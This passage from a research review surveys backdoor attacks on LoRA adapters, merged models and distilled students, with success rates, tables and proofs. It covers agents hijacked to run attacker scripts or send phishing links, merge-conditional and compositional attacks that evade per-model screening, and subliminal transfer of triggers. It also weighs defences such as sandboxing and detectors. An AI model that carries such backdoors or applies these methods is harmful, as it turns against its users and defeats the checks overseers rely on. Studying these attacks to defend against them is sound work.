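This works because the backdoor and the useful skill tend to occupy different parts of an adapter. A language model alternates between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. An adapter can change either kind or both. In the 2024 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues removed one part at a time from a backdoored mathematics adapter. Without the feed-forward part, the share of responses containing the attacker's brand name fell from 92.5% to 35%, while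 the mathematics score held steady. Removing any single attention part left the share at 75% or more. In a later test on Llama 3.1, removing the feed-forward part reduced attack success from 100% to 0%.

If a task adapter changes only attention layers and the backdoor adapter changes only feed-forward layers, the two have no weights in common. The combined adapter contains both in full, so nothing dilutes the backdoor. Most of the Llama 2 adapters (1,299) changed only two of the attention matrices.

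Most Llama 3.1 adapters also change the feed-forward layers, so their changes overlap with the backdoor's. The backdoor still succeeded 95% of the time when combined with such adapters for commonsense questions. A backdoor adapter spread over all the layers succeeded only 61.5% of the time.

The next table gives the main results for the feed-forward backdoor, averaged over adapters with different layouts and over three chosen behaviours: answering harmful requests, insulting the user and refusing to help.

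| Base model and task | Accuracy, clean adapter | Accuracy, backdoored adapter | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, commonsense questions | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1, medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1, programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral, commonsense questions | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Mistral, medical questions | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral, programming | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

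The adapters kept most of their question-answering skill after the attack, but the Mistral adapter lost over two-fifths of its programming accuracy. Anyone comparing adapters on a programming test would probably choose another. With a second version of the attack, which gives the combined adapter the same layout as most uploads, the Mistral adapter scored higher on programming (26.3%), but the backdoor's success rate on commonsense questions fell to 72.6%. In a role-playing test on Llama 3.1, the feed-forward backdoor succeeded 96.4% of the time and barely affected how well the model imitated a television character.

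The averages probably overstate the evidence that the backdoor makes models answer harmful requests. With adapters that changed only two attention matrices, a simpler combination method had success rates of 11% for insults and 14.5% for refusals, but 100% for harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* confirmed, so some of these models may have answered harmful requests without the trigger too. Liu and colleagues do not report a false trigger rate for this behaviour. The evidence is stronger for insults and refusals, where the feed-forward backdoor succeeded 93.5% and 96% of the time with the same adapters. When the input contained only part of the trigger, these two behaviours appeared about 4% of the time.

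### A compromised adapter with access to tools

The harm a backdoor can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. Dong and colleagues gave a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model access to a computer's command line so that it could act as an agent, running commands to carry out a user's requests. The attacker wanted a routine request to install a popular program to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. The researchers used a harmless script in place of malware.

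The researchers tested 100 rewordings of the request, because a real user would be unlikely to type the attacker's exact words. Ordinary backdoor training made the agent run the script in up to 64% of cases. Their own attack, Fusion, reached 86% in the best of its three versions. It trains an adapter very strongly on the link between the trigger and the attacker's response, then adds it to a useful adapter, which restores normal behaviour on other inputs. None of 100 unrelated requests set off the backdoor. The other two versions of Fusion reached only 23% and 28%.

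A second test gave the agent access to email, and the attacker wanted it to send a phishing link instead of the user's message. Fusion failed. Ordinary backdoor training put the link into 45% or 63% of responses when lower shares of the training data were malicious, but failed at the highest share. Dong and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions for the email tool may have interfered with learning the backdoor. An attacker therefore cannot assume that an adapter that hijacks one tool will hijack another.

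Backdoors that only change what the model writes were more reliable. A medical adapter for ChatGLM2, a Chinese and English model, was trained on data in which 1% of the examples were malicious. It recommended the attacker's drug in more than 92.5% of its responses to questions containing the trigger. When volunteers compared compromised and clean LLaMA models' answers to ordinary questions, they slightly preferred those from the compromised models.

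Dong and colleagues also tried to remove their backdoors by training the adapters further on clean data, but attack success remained high even after twice the original number of steps. They recommend running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a command can do, or filtering the agents' output. This seems sensible because neither measure depends on finding the backdoor.

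They expected the same threat in image generators, whose users rely heavily on adapters. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) later demonstrated it with an adapter that makes a generator produce the attacker's chosen picture when the prompt contains a trigger word. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time.

### Backdooring a published adapter without its training data

An attacker may prefer to copy an adapter that already has a useful skill, but its training data is often unavailable. Chen and colleagues found that about 89% of adapters either had unreleased training data or used public datasets. This figure combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how many adapters an attacker couldn't retrain for lack of data.

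The attack needs only the adapter's weights and public description. The attacker wants a copy that performs its advertised task as well as the original but contains a backdoor. To make one, the attacker generates stand-in training examples, trains a malicious version on them, and blends that version with the original while protecting the weights that matter most to the task. The table shows the results for the four main adapters.

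| Adapter's purpose | Attacker's chosen behaviour | Attack success | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | Label harmful content as safe | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| General chatbot | Describe a politician negatively | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Masking personal information | Leave it visible | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Answering medical questions | Recommend a certain brand | 67.1% | 33.8% |

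Task performance was at most 1.4 points lower than the original's, and slightly higher for two of the adapters. Two other adapters, one for Russian satirical news and one for database queries, had success rates of 94% and false trigger rates of 14% and 26%.

The result is most worrying for the safety judge. Its false trigger rate was only 2 percentage points above the clean adapter's 4.7%, so the backdoor would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. The medical adapter is much less stealthy, since users would probably become suspicious of a chatbot that recommends the same brand in a third of its answers without the trigger. Even so, the attack did better than the simplest alternative, fine-tuning the published adapter directly on malicious examples. That method had similar success rates, but its false trigger rates ranged from 15% to 78%.

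### How well the attacks hold up in other tests

Two teams reran Fusion, with different results. When Liu and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 adapters for commonsense questions, the attack succeeded 89.5% of the time, but accuracy fell from 87.5% to 80.9%. In their role-playing test, it cut the imitation score from 26.8 to 6.1. When Chen and colleagues used an adapted version of Fusion, the adapters kept most of their task performance, but the attack succeeded only 21% to 64% of the time.

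Both results suggest that it is hard to make an adapter malicious while keeping it useful. *JailbreakLoRA* (2026) attributes this to the two goals being largely unrelated and tending to interfere during training. But Fusion did not always perform worse. On Mistral programming adapters, it kept more accuracy than either version of the attack that Liu and colleagues recommend, with about the same success rate.

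*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, which treats the distribution of malicious adapters as a separate type of attack, tested representative fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions. Their success depended heavily on the base model and did not rise steadily with its size. Some attacks that edit weights directly had worked on earlier models but had much less effect on recent ones. Success rates measured on Llama or Mistral may therefore not apply to newer base models.

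### What limits the threat

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, because its matrices have to match the shapes of that model's matrices and the changes they make depend on that model's weights. An attacker who wants to reach both Llama and Mistral users has to train a backdoor for each. This is a modest obstacle, because so many people use the same few base models.

Moving a backdoored adapter to a derivative of its base model can weaken the backdoor, even though the weight shapes match. Dong and colleagues combined ordinary backdoor adapters with the weight changes from four LLaMA derivatives. In the 7-billion-parameter versions, attack success fell from nearly 100% to at most 2.1%. In the 33-billion-parameter versions, it ranged from 0% to 92%. Fusion, a method they designed for such combinations, succeeded 80% to 100% of the time across all sizes.

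Users can also weaken an adapter by loading it at reduced strength or merging it with others. When Liu and colleagues halved the contributions of both the task adapter and the feed-forward backdoor, attack success fell from 91% to 67%. Yin and colleagues found that a malicious model trained with LoRA is also weaker in a later merge unless the attacker amplifies its changes. But attackers can design adapters that do harm only when users combine them.

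The attack also depends on users, who must pick the malicious adapter from hundreds of others and later enter the trigger. Liu and colleagues leave both steps out of their experiments because the attacker does not control them. They argue that a useful adapter will attract downloads and that an attacker can choose a trigger phrase people are likely to use. Both assumptions are plausible, but nobody in these studies uploaded an adapter to see how many people would download it, which would have been hard to do ethically. Hubs could screen adapters before publishing them, but Chen and colleagues report that one detector built for this purpose missed all their backdoored adapters.

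None of these studies documents a malicious adapter with a backdoor in its weights outside the laboratory. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and, on its advice, searched for such adapters in the reports on huntr, a site that pays people for finding security flaws in AI software. They found none. The search dates from about 2024, so it does not cover more recent uploads. It is also weak evidence about earlier ones, since a user who never enters the trigger would have no reason to report the adapter.

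## The view that harmless models can combine into a harmful one

Attacks such as BadMerging start with a model that already has a working backdoor, so a good enough inspection before merging could catch them. But some researchers argue that inspecting each model separately can never guarantee a safe merge, because harmful behaviour may first appear when somebody combines the models.

A two-layer network shows how this could happen. Suppose the first layer of model A sends a signal of strength 5 when the trigger appears, but A's second layer gives it no weight. Model B's second layer would double that signal and add it to the score for the attacker's label, but B's first layer never sends it. Each model therefore behaves normally alone. A network with both changes at full strength gives the attacker's label 5 × 2 = 10 extra points. Merging with coefficients of 0.3 shrinks both changes, so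 the label gets only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 extra points, and low coefficients would greatly weaken an attack of this kind. Real attacks need not work this way, but the example explains why finding no problem in either model proves little about the combination.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* makes a similar argument about models that stay separate. An attacker can give the hard but innocent parts of a task to a capable, well-aligned model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker, misaligned one.

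Researchers have built at least four attacks that use this principle against merged models and adapters. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeBackdoor, in which the attacker trains several models together. Chen, Chen and colleagues use a method called SMOKE to create their merge-conditional backdoor, which needs only one malicious model. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanMerge, which alters two models. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) uses two adapters that the attacker recommends together.

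| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Trigger | Success before merging | Success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MergeBackdoor | Two or more models | Yes | Same as random guessing | Nearly 100% |
| SMOKE | One model | Yes | 0% | 86% to 96% |
| TrojanMerge | Two models | No | 3% to 29% | 72% to 85% |
| Colluding LoRA (Qwen2.5) | Two adapters | No | 0% | 91% or 100%, depending on the classifier |

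TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA make the combined model answer harmful requests in general, without a trigger, so they are compositional attacks rather than backdoors in the strict sense. The lack of a trigger also makes them easier to notice, because an ordinary safety test of the combined model should reveal them.

### A model at the edge of the safe region

Chen and colleagues treat a model's weights $\theta$ as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss $L(\theta)$ is low when the model refuses a harmful request that contains the trigger. The safe region is the set of points where $L(\theta) \le \epsilon$, for some chosen threshold $\epsilon$. Merging moves the attacker's model by a shift $\nu$:

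$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{adv}} + \nu$$

In task arithmetic, if the attacker's model has the coefficient $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$, the shift is

$$\nu = (\lambda_{\text{adv}} - 1)\,\tau_{\text{adv}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

It therefore includes both the other models' task vectors and any shrinking of the attacker's own.

The theorem assumes that the shift is at most $\rho$ long, that the loss changes smoothly with the weights, and that some weights lie outside the safe region. It also assumes that at some point $\theta_b$ on the boundary, a possible shift points towards higher loss, or $\nabla L(\theta_b) \cdot \nu > 0$. It then makes two claims:

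- Existence: there is a model $\theta_{\text{adv}}$ inside the safe region for which $\theta_{\text{adv}} + \nu$ is outside it.
- Location: every such model lies within a distance $\rho$ of the boundary.

In a simplified example, a model might have a single weight and refuse triggered requests as long as that weight is at most 10. Suppose merging can change the weight by at most 2. A model at 9 refuses, but a shift of +2 takes it to 11 and activates the backdoor. A model at 7 is safe from any such merge because it can only reach 9. Being close to the threshold isn't enough to activate the backdoor, since a shift of −2 would take the model at 9 to 7, where it still refuses.

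The location claim is the more secure of the two. A straight path from a safe point to an unsafe one has to cross the boundary, so the boundary is no farther from the safe point than the unsafe point is. But Chen and colleagues give no way to measure that distance in a real language model, so a hub could not use it as a test.

The proof of the existence claim, as written, covers only shifts small enough to land in the unsafe region, because the slope at the boundary describes only what happens close by. Suppose the one-weight model is unsafe between 10 and 10.5 but safe again above that. The proof puts the attacker's model just on the safe side of the boundary, say at 9.9, and a shift of 2 would carry it past the unsafe strip to 11.9. A model at 8.3 would still work, because the same shift would take it to 10.3, but the proof doesn't place the model there.

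The theorem also concerns only triggered requests. It doesn't show that the merged model still refuses harmful requests without the trigger, which a backdoor requires. It doesn't show that training can find a suitable model either, or that one model will work with many unknown partners. The evidence for these three claims comes from experiments.

SMOKE is designed to produce such a model by simulating merges during training and focusing on the shifts that make the backdoor hardest to activate. When Chen and colleagues used random shifts instead, attack success after merging was at most 12.5%, so ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce this kind of backdoor by accident.

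### How well the one-model attack works

Chen and colleagues presented the malicious model as a safety specialist, which a developer might add to a merge to make the merged model refuse more harmful requests. They made versions based on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.5. Before merging, all three refused all 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. Once merged with one or two other models, they answered 86% to 96% of the triggered requests. The false trigger rate was 0% for Qwen3.5, 3% to 4% for Gemma and 8% to 18% for Llama.

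In these figures, any response without a typical refusal phrase counts as a success. When responses also had to contain harmful content, as judged by a language model, attack success rates were 72% to 86%. By this measure, the Gemma models merged with TIES answered about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger, so their backdoor was less well hidden.

A developer who tested the merge could easily conclude that the malicious model had helped. Adding it to a merge of Llama models raised the score on a standard safety test from 73.8% to 83.3%, though the coding score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%.

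The main tests used a merging coefficient of 1, more than three times the common value of 0.3. In a merge of two Qwen3.5 models, the backdoor still succeeded 91.7% of the time at 0.4, the lowest fixed coefficient in the study. Averaging four or more models largely disabled the backdoor. The geometry also helps explain this result, since the merged model ends up close to the base model and the other contributors, all of which are safe.

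Being so near the edge also makes the malicious model fragile. When Chen and colleagues compressed the unmerged Llama model by storing its weights as 8-bit numbers, it answered 91.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 72.5% without it. A hub might therefore expose some of these models by compressing them before a routine safety test. But further training on 1,000 ordinary instructions did not activate the backdoor.

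### Attacks that need two or more parts

MergeBackdoor, an attack by Wang and colleagues, uses models that are harmless separately but produce a backdoored model when merged. In an ordinary malicious merge, one of the models is already harmful and compromises the result. The MergeBackdoor attacker trains the separate models to ignore the trigger and their merged version to respond to it. Wang and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers, BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral, using 12 datasets in total and four merging methods. The backdoor survived when the merge also included clean models, so the attacker does not have to control every model. But the user has to choose the attacker's models together, which Chen and colleagues consider less realistic than choosing one.

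TrojanMerge starts from a weight change $\Delta$ that would make the merged model stop refusing. The attacker splits it into two parts that average to the whole:

$$\frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{2} = \Delta$$

For example, a weight could be lowered by 10 in one model and raised by 4 in the other, so that it is 3 lower in the merged model. Li and colleagues choose the parts so that each altered model should still refuse harmful requests and keep most of its skills. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

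| Model family | Original models alone | Altered models alone | Originals merged | Altered models merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% and 8.1% | 26.3% and 29.0% | 1.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% and 1.9% | 23.3% and 3.1% | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0% and 21.9% | 23.1% and 26.2% | 24.0% | 85.4% |

Li and colleagues describe the altered models as about as safe as the originals. That is fair for Mistral, but in one of the Llama 2 models the share of harmful answers rose from 3% to 26%. The alteration also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 5 to 16 points. Carefully comparing the altered models with the originals would probably raise suspicion about most of the altered ones.

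The merged results are also close to a best case for the attacker, because Li and colleagues searched for the merging settings that produced the most harmful answers. When they multiplied the combined weight change by 0.4 instead of 1, the Llama 3 merge gave harmful answers 20% of the time. The rate began to climb steeply at about 0.6, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.3 for each of the two models. TrojanMerge may therefore be unreliable at the settings many people use. The attack also weakened when one model dominated the merge. With 90% of the weight on one Mistral model, the rate of harmful answers was 46.9%.

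*Colluding LoRA* applies the idea to adapters, which users often run at full strength, so dilution is less of an obstacle. One adapter made the model write in a Shakespearean style and the other helped with mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B answered none of the harmful requests in one test set with either adapter alone, but with both it answered 100% according to one classifier and 91% according to another. The pair reached 98% on Llama 3. The attack succeeded less often on a second test set, probably because the adapters had been trained on requests similar to those in the first.

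Combining either adapter with an unrelated coding adapter left the model about as safe as it was with the coding adapter alone. The effect therefore depends on this pair, and an attacker needs a way to get users to combine the two, such as recommending both in the adapters' documentation. Splitting the attack over three adapters made each one look safer, but fewer users would install all three.

### Checking the combination instead of the parts

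*Colluding LoRA* argues that hubs cannot solve this problem by testing combinations of adapters, because there are too many. A collection of 10,000 adapters contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

The argument is weaker for pairs than for larger groups, since only adapters for the same base model can work together, which limits the number of pairs to test. The 1,909 adapters that Liu and colleagues counted for Llama-2-7B form about 1.8 million pairs. Testing them all at one minute each would take one machine about three and a half years, but a large hub with enough hardware could do it in days. Testing every group of three would take more than 2,000 years on one machine. Users have a much easier task because they only need to test the combination they plan to run.

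Testing the finished model works less well against attacks with a trigger, since the tester doesn't know what the trigger is. Chen and colleagues tried BEAT, a detector that checks incoming requests for signs of a backdoor. Its score for separating triggered from clean requests, where 50% is guessing, was 50% to 57% on the unmerged malicious models and 94% to 100% after merging. This is encouraging for someone running the detector while the model is in use. It doesn't help a developer confirm in advance that the merged model is clean, because BEAT can detect the backdoor only when somebody enters the trigger.

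A developer could also try to clean the merged model without looking for a backdoor first. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to do this on a merge of the malicious Qwen3.5 model with a coding model. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, and fine-tuning here means brief training on refusals. CROW trains the model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer when its input changes slightly. The table gives attack success after each method.

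| Cleaning after merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Pruning | 25.0% | 81.7% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 25.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| CROW | 0% | 89.2% | 0% |

Cleaning helped considerably on models merged with task arithmetic or DARE, but two of the three cleaning methods failed on models merged with TIES. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is how TIES chooses a direction for each weight, but they did not test this. Fine-tuning was the only cleaning method that helped in all three cases, and in two of them it still left at least a fifth of the attacks working.

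Pruning and CROW reduced attack success to 0% under all three merging methods when applied to the malicious model before merging. Fine-tuning instead activated the backdoor in the unmerged model, raising attack success from 0% to 95.8%, and the backdoor carried over into every merge. This fine-tuning, which trained the model on refusals, had apparently moved it out of the safe region before merging.

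## Does a student need to see the trigger, and is it the teacher or the data that teaches it?

In October 2026, *Beyond Owls* showed that a student can sometimes learn a trigger it never sees, if it starts from the same base model as its teacher. This contradicts an assumption behind the view that distillation filters out backdoors. When the training data does contain the trigger, the student might learn the backdoor from the poisoned examples and hardly need a backdoored teacher. How the student learns the backdoor affects whether a developer should worry more about the teacher or the data.

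### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the lists, and this student developed the same preference.

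The effect can be strong. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student on a million number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, and the student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

The lists can pass on the preference without containing anything like a code. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced the numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher started a list with each number. The altered lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the order of the numbers probably matters more in OLMo.

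### Why a shared base model helps

Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and planting the backdoor changes the teacher's weights by the task vector $\tau$. On an unrelated prompt $u$, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly $J_u \tau$, where the matrix $J_u$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is

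$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J_u^\top J_u\, \tau$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying by $\tau$ shows how far this step points in the teacher's direction:

$$\tau \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \| J_u \tau \|^2 \ge 0$$

The step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly in the same direction whenever the backdoor has altered the teacher's outputs on $u$. If the backdoor left those outputs unchanged, $J_u \tau$ is zero and the student learns nothing about the backdoor, which is the assumption behind the filtering argument.

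An invented example with two weights shows why a student might acquire only part of a backdoor. Suppose raising either weight by 1 raises the model's score for the number 7 by 1, but only the first weight affects whether the model answers in French. Planting the backdoor raises the teacher's first weight by 2, so its score for 7 also rises by 2. A student trained to copy that score raises both weights equally, by 1 each, which matches the teacher's score but makes only half of the change that produces French. In a different base model, the weights that affect the score for 7 might not affect whether the model answers in French.

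*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the student's first step near the shared starting point, and later steps may drift away. A teacher that has moved far from the base model gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller part of the change.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analysed a small teacher network that recognises handwritten digits and has extra outputs with no meaning. They trained students only to copy those extra outputs on random noise. The students learned to recognise digits, but only if they started from the teacher's initial weights.

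*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete explanation for language models. Telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its internal state. A student trained on number lists written by that model learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists almost stopped the preference from transferring. The researchers think the effect rarely transfers between different models because they represent the same concept with different vectors.

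### A backdoor passed on through lists of numbers

A backdoor is harder to pass on than a preference because the student has to learn both the behaviour and when to show it. *Beyond Owls* tested this with a Qwen teacher that answered in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The students were copies of the same base model, trained on about 90,000 of the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French. They learned from the teacher's probabilities, but only for tokens that can occur in such lists, so they received no direct information about French words.

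The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with the female names they had trained on. The students did so on 23.5% of those prompts and on 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names the teachers had never trained on, and on 17.3% of prompts phrased in a new way. The students had therefore learned something close to the teachers' rule, not just a general tendency to answer in French.

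The average comes from three runs, each with its own teacher and student, and their rates varied widely (15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%). The students' underlying tendencies were closer together. Changing a male name to a female one shifted the log probability of a French answer relative to an English one by 10.0, 10.5 and 15.6 in the students, compared with an average of 42.1 in the teachers. A student can learn a good part of the rule before it often answers in French, so a test that only counts French answers could miss it.

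A student trained only on the teacher's text also learned the backdoor, though much more slowly. It trained on 4.5 million number lists, 50 times as many as in the main experiment, and gave its first French answers after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0% on prompts with female names but had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training, with 0.0% on the other prompts. This result is only loosely comparable with the main experiment, because there was only one such student and its teacher had a steering vector instead of an adapter. The result also suggests that a single vector can carry a conditional rule.

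Two choices in the main experiment probably made transfer easier than it would be in practice. The researchers kept only the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. They also limited the teacher's and student's adapters to the attention layers. With adapters of the same rank on all layers, the students answered in French at most 1% of the time. *Beyond Owls* presents the result as proof that such transfer is possible and does not estimate how common it is.

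The effect may also depend on the student's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that subliminal preferences weakened or disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Nobody has reported the same test for the French backdoor.

### Is the shared base model necessary?

Until recently, most of the evidence suggested that teacher and student must share a base model. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argued that a student can learn from data with no meaning of its own only because it shares the teacher's arbitrary internal connections. *Beyond Owls* tested a skill, counting letters, and also found no transfer between base models. Training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised a Qwen student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, but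 a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as before. The Nemotron model could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

Tang and colleagues showed that a shared base model is not required for subliminal learning in general. They paired teachers with students that differed from them in random starting weights before pretraining, order or content of pretraining data, size, or architecture. Each teacher preferred a certain animal and wrote number lists. The table gives the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median gain among those students.

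| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
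| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was real but usually weak. For the Pythia pairs that differed in both respects, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586. But the median gains were less than 1 point, even though they include only students that beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

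*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found a similar gap in larger chat models. Training on a million lists made the Qwen student strongly prefer cats, but a Llama student trained on the same lists named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000.

Results differed for on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text the student wrote. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, with no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's base model. But in this setup the teacher can pass on the preference directly, by giving the word "bear" a slightly higher probability. When they excluded animal names from the comparison in a related test, transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared. The results are good evidence that preferences pass between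 models through the teacher's probabilities, but weaker evidence that they pass subliminally.

All of this cross-model evidence concerns preferences. *Beyond Owls* tested its backdoor only on students that shared the teacher's base model. Even simple preferences transfer weakly between different models through numbers, so a conditional rule would probably transfer even more weakly. Choosing a student from another model family therefore seems a useful precaution for a developer who trains on text alone.

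Giving the student different starting weights would be less useful if it learned from the teacher's probabilities. In experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, the smaller Gemma student differed in size from its teacher, so the two could not have had the same starting weights. After learning from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions, the student refused 17% to 27% of prompts containing a made-up word or number used as a trigger, compared with 2.5% to 6% before.

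### Why other studies found nothing in the text

Mansurov and colleagues found no backdoor in students that learned from text alone, even when the text consisted of number lists. This fits the later result in *Beyond Owls*. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 lists, and the student in *Beyond Owls* needed more than 1,000 times as many before it first answered in French. They also trained all the student's weights, and *Beyond Owls* found that transfer tended to weaken as the number of trainable weights grew.

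When the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, 3,000 lists were enough for some transfer. The larger Gemma student refused 35% of prompts containing one of the number triggers, up from 5.5%. Unlike the French experiment, this one did not restrict the probabilities to number tokens, so the student could also learn from the teacher's probabilities for words that begin a refusal.

The letter-counting result suggests that the kind of trait matters as well as the amount of data. About 11,000 written answers were enough to improve the Qwen student's counting, compared with millions of lists for the backdoor. The two experiments used different models and data, but a skill that affects many of the teacher's answers should show up more in the training data than a rule designed to stay inactive. De Muri and colleagues similarly suspect that older backdoors mostly failed to transfer because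 their triggers rarely occur in distillation data.

For conventional backdoors, training on a few thousand examples of text without the trigger still seems fairly safe, but this is less clear for millions. *Beyond Owls* notes that commercial distillation datasets are likely to be larger and more varied than its own, which might strengthen the effect, but it did not test this.

### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

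If some prompts do contain the trigger, a student can learn a backdoor from far fewer examples. Sumit and colleagues asked how much the teacher contributes in that case. Their teachers, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, gave a fixed refusal when the prompt contained a rare two-letter string. The string appeared at a random place in the prompt for some teachers and always at the end for others. The students, smaller models from the same families, trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

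Sumit and colleagues also wanted to know whether a student had learned the exact trigger or refused whenever it saw an odd string. They therefore tested six other two-letter strings and defined selectivity as

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where $A$ is the refusal rate with the real trigger and $C_j$ the rate with the $j$-th control string. The Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of triggered prompts and 51% of prompts with a control string, so their selectivity was 45 percentage points. Their students refused 16% and 19%, which gives −3 points. They refused somewhat more often than they did on clean prompts, but they had not learned the trigger.

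Selectivity can show that a backdoor is imprecise when the conditional gap makes it look precise. The Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end refused 99.5% of triggered prompts and 0.3% of clean ones, a gap of 99 points. But they also refused 99.0% of prompts with a control string, so their selectivity was only 0.5 points, and a user could set off the backdoor by ending a prompt with almost any stray pair of letters.

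For comparison, Sumit and colleagues trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers, except on the 150 triggered prompts, where the answer was always the fixed refusal. The table gives selectivity in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
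| Qwen, random | 45.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, end | 0.5 | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, random | 61.2 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama, end | 29.4 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemma, random | 85.8 | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma, end | 86.6 | 80.5 | 77.1 |

When the trigger was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. The Llama students also became far more selective than their teachers. When the trigger could be anywhere, the students needed a teacher to learn the backdoor selectively, perhaps because 150 examples in 150 different contexts give a less consistent signal.

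The Qwen student, the smallest of the three at 0.5 billion parameters, needed the teacher even when the trigger was at the end. Most of the teacher's effect came through the text it wrote. Qwen students refused 95% of triggered prompts after full distillation, 62% after training on the teacher's text alone, and about 10% without a teacher. The triggered examples had the same answers in the last two cases, so the difference between them must come from the 2,850 clean examples.

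Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student can imitate the teacher's writing more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the poisoned examples, but they did not test this. The clean text might instead have carried traces of the backdoor, though any such traces were not enough by themselves to teach the student the backdoor. When none of the prompts contained the trigger, selectivity stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every family.

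The data also determined where in the prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end still refused 44% to 89% of prompts when it appeared in the middle. Their distilled students refused 85% to 88% of prompts with the trigger at the end, but only 10% to 14% with it in the middle. Students trained without a teacher also responded mainly to a trigger at the end. A tester who tried the trigger only in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had mostly removed the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing several positions and training a student without the teacher for comparison.

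The result also depended on how many prompts were poisoned. With the trigger at the end, 60 were too few for the Qwen student, 150 were enough, and 300 made little further difference. Since the dataset always had 3,000 prompts, it is unclear whether the number or the share of poisoned prompts mattered. If it was the number, 150 could be enough in a much larger dataset, where they would be harder to notice.

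### Poisoned data with a clean teacher

The students without a teacher show what poisoned answers can do, but in distillation the teacher normally supplies the answers. A clean teacher would respond to a triggered prompt as usual, which should undo the poisoning. Ma tested this in image classifiers whose students learned from both the dataset's labels and the teacher's probabilities:

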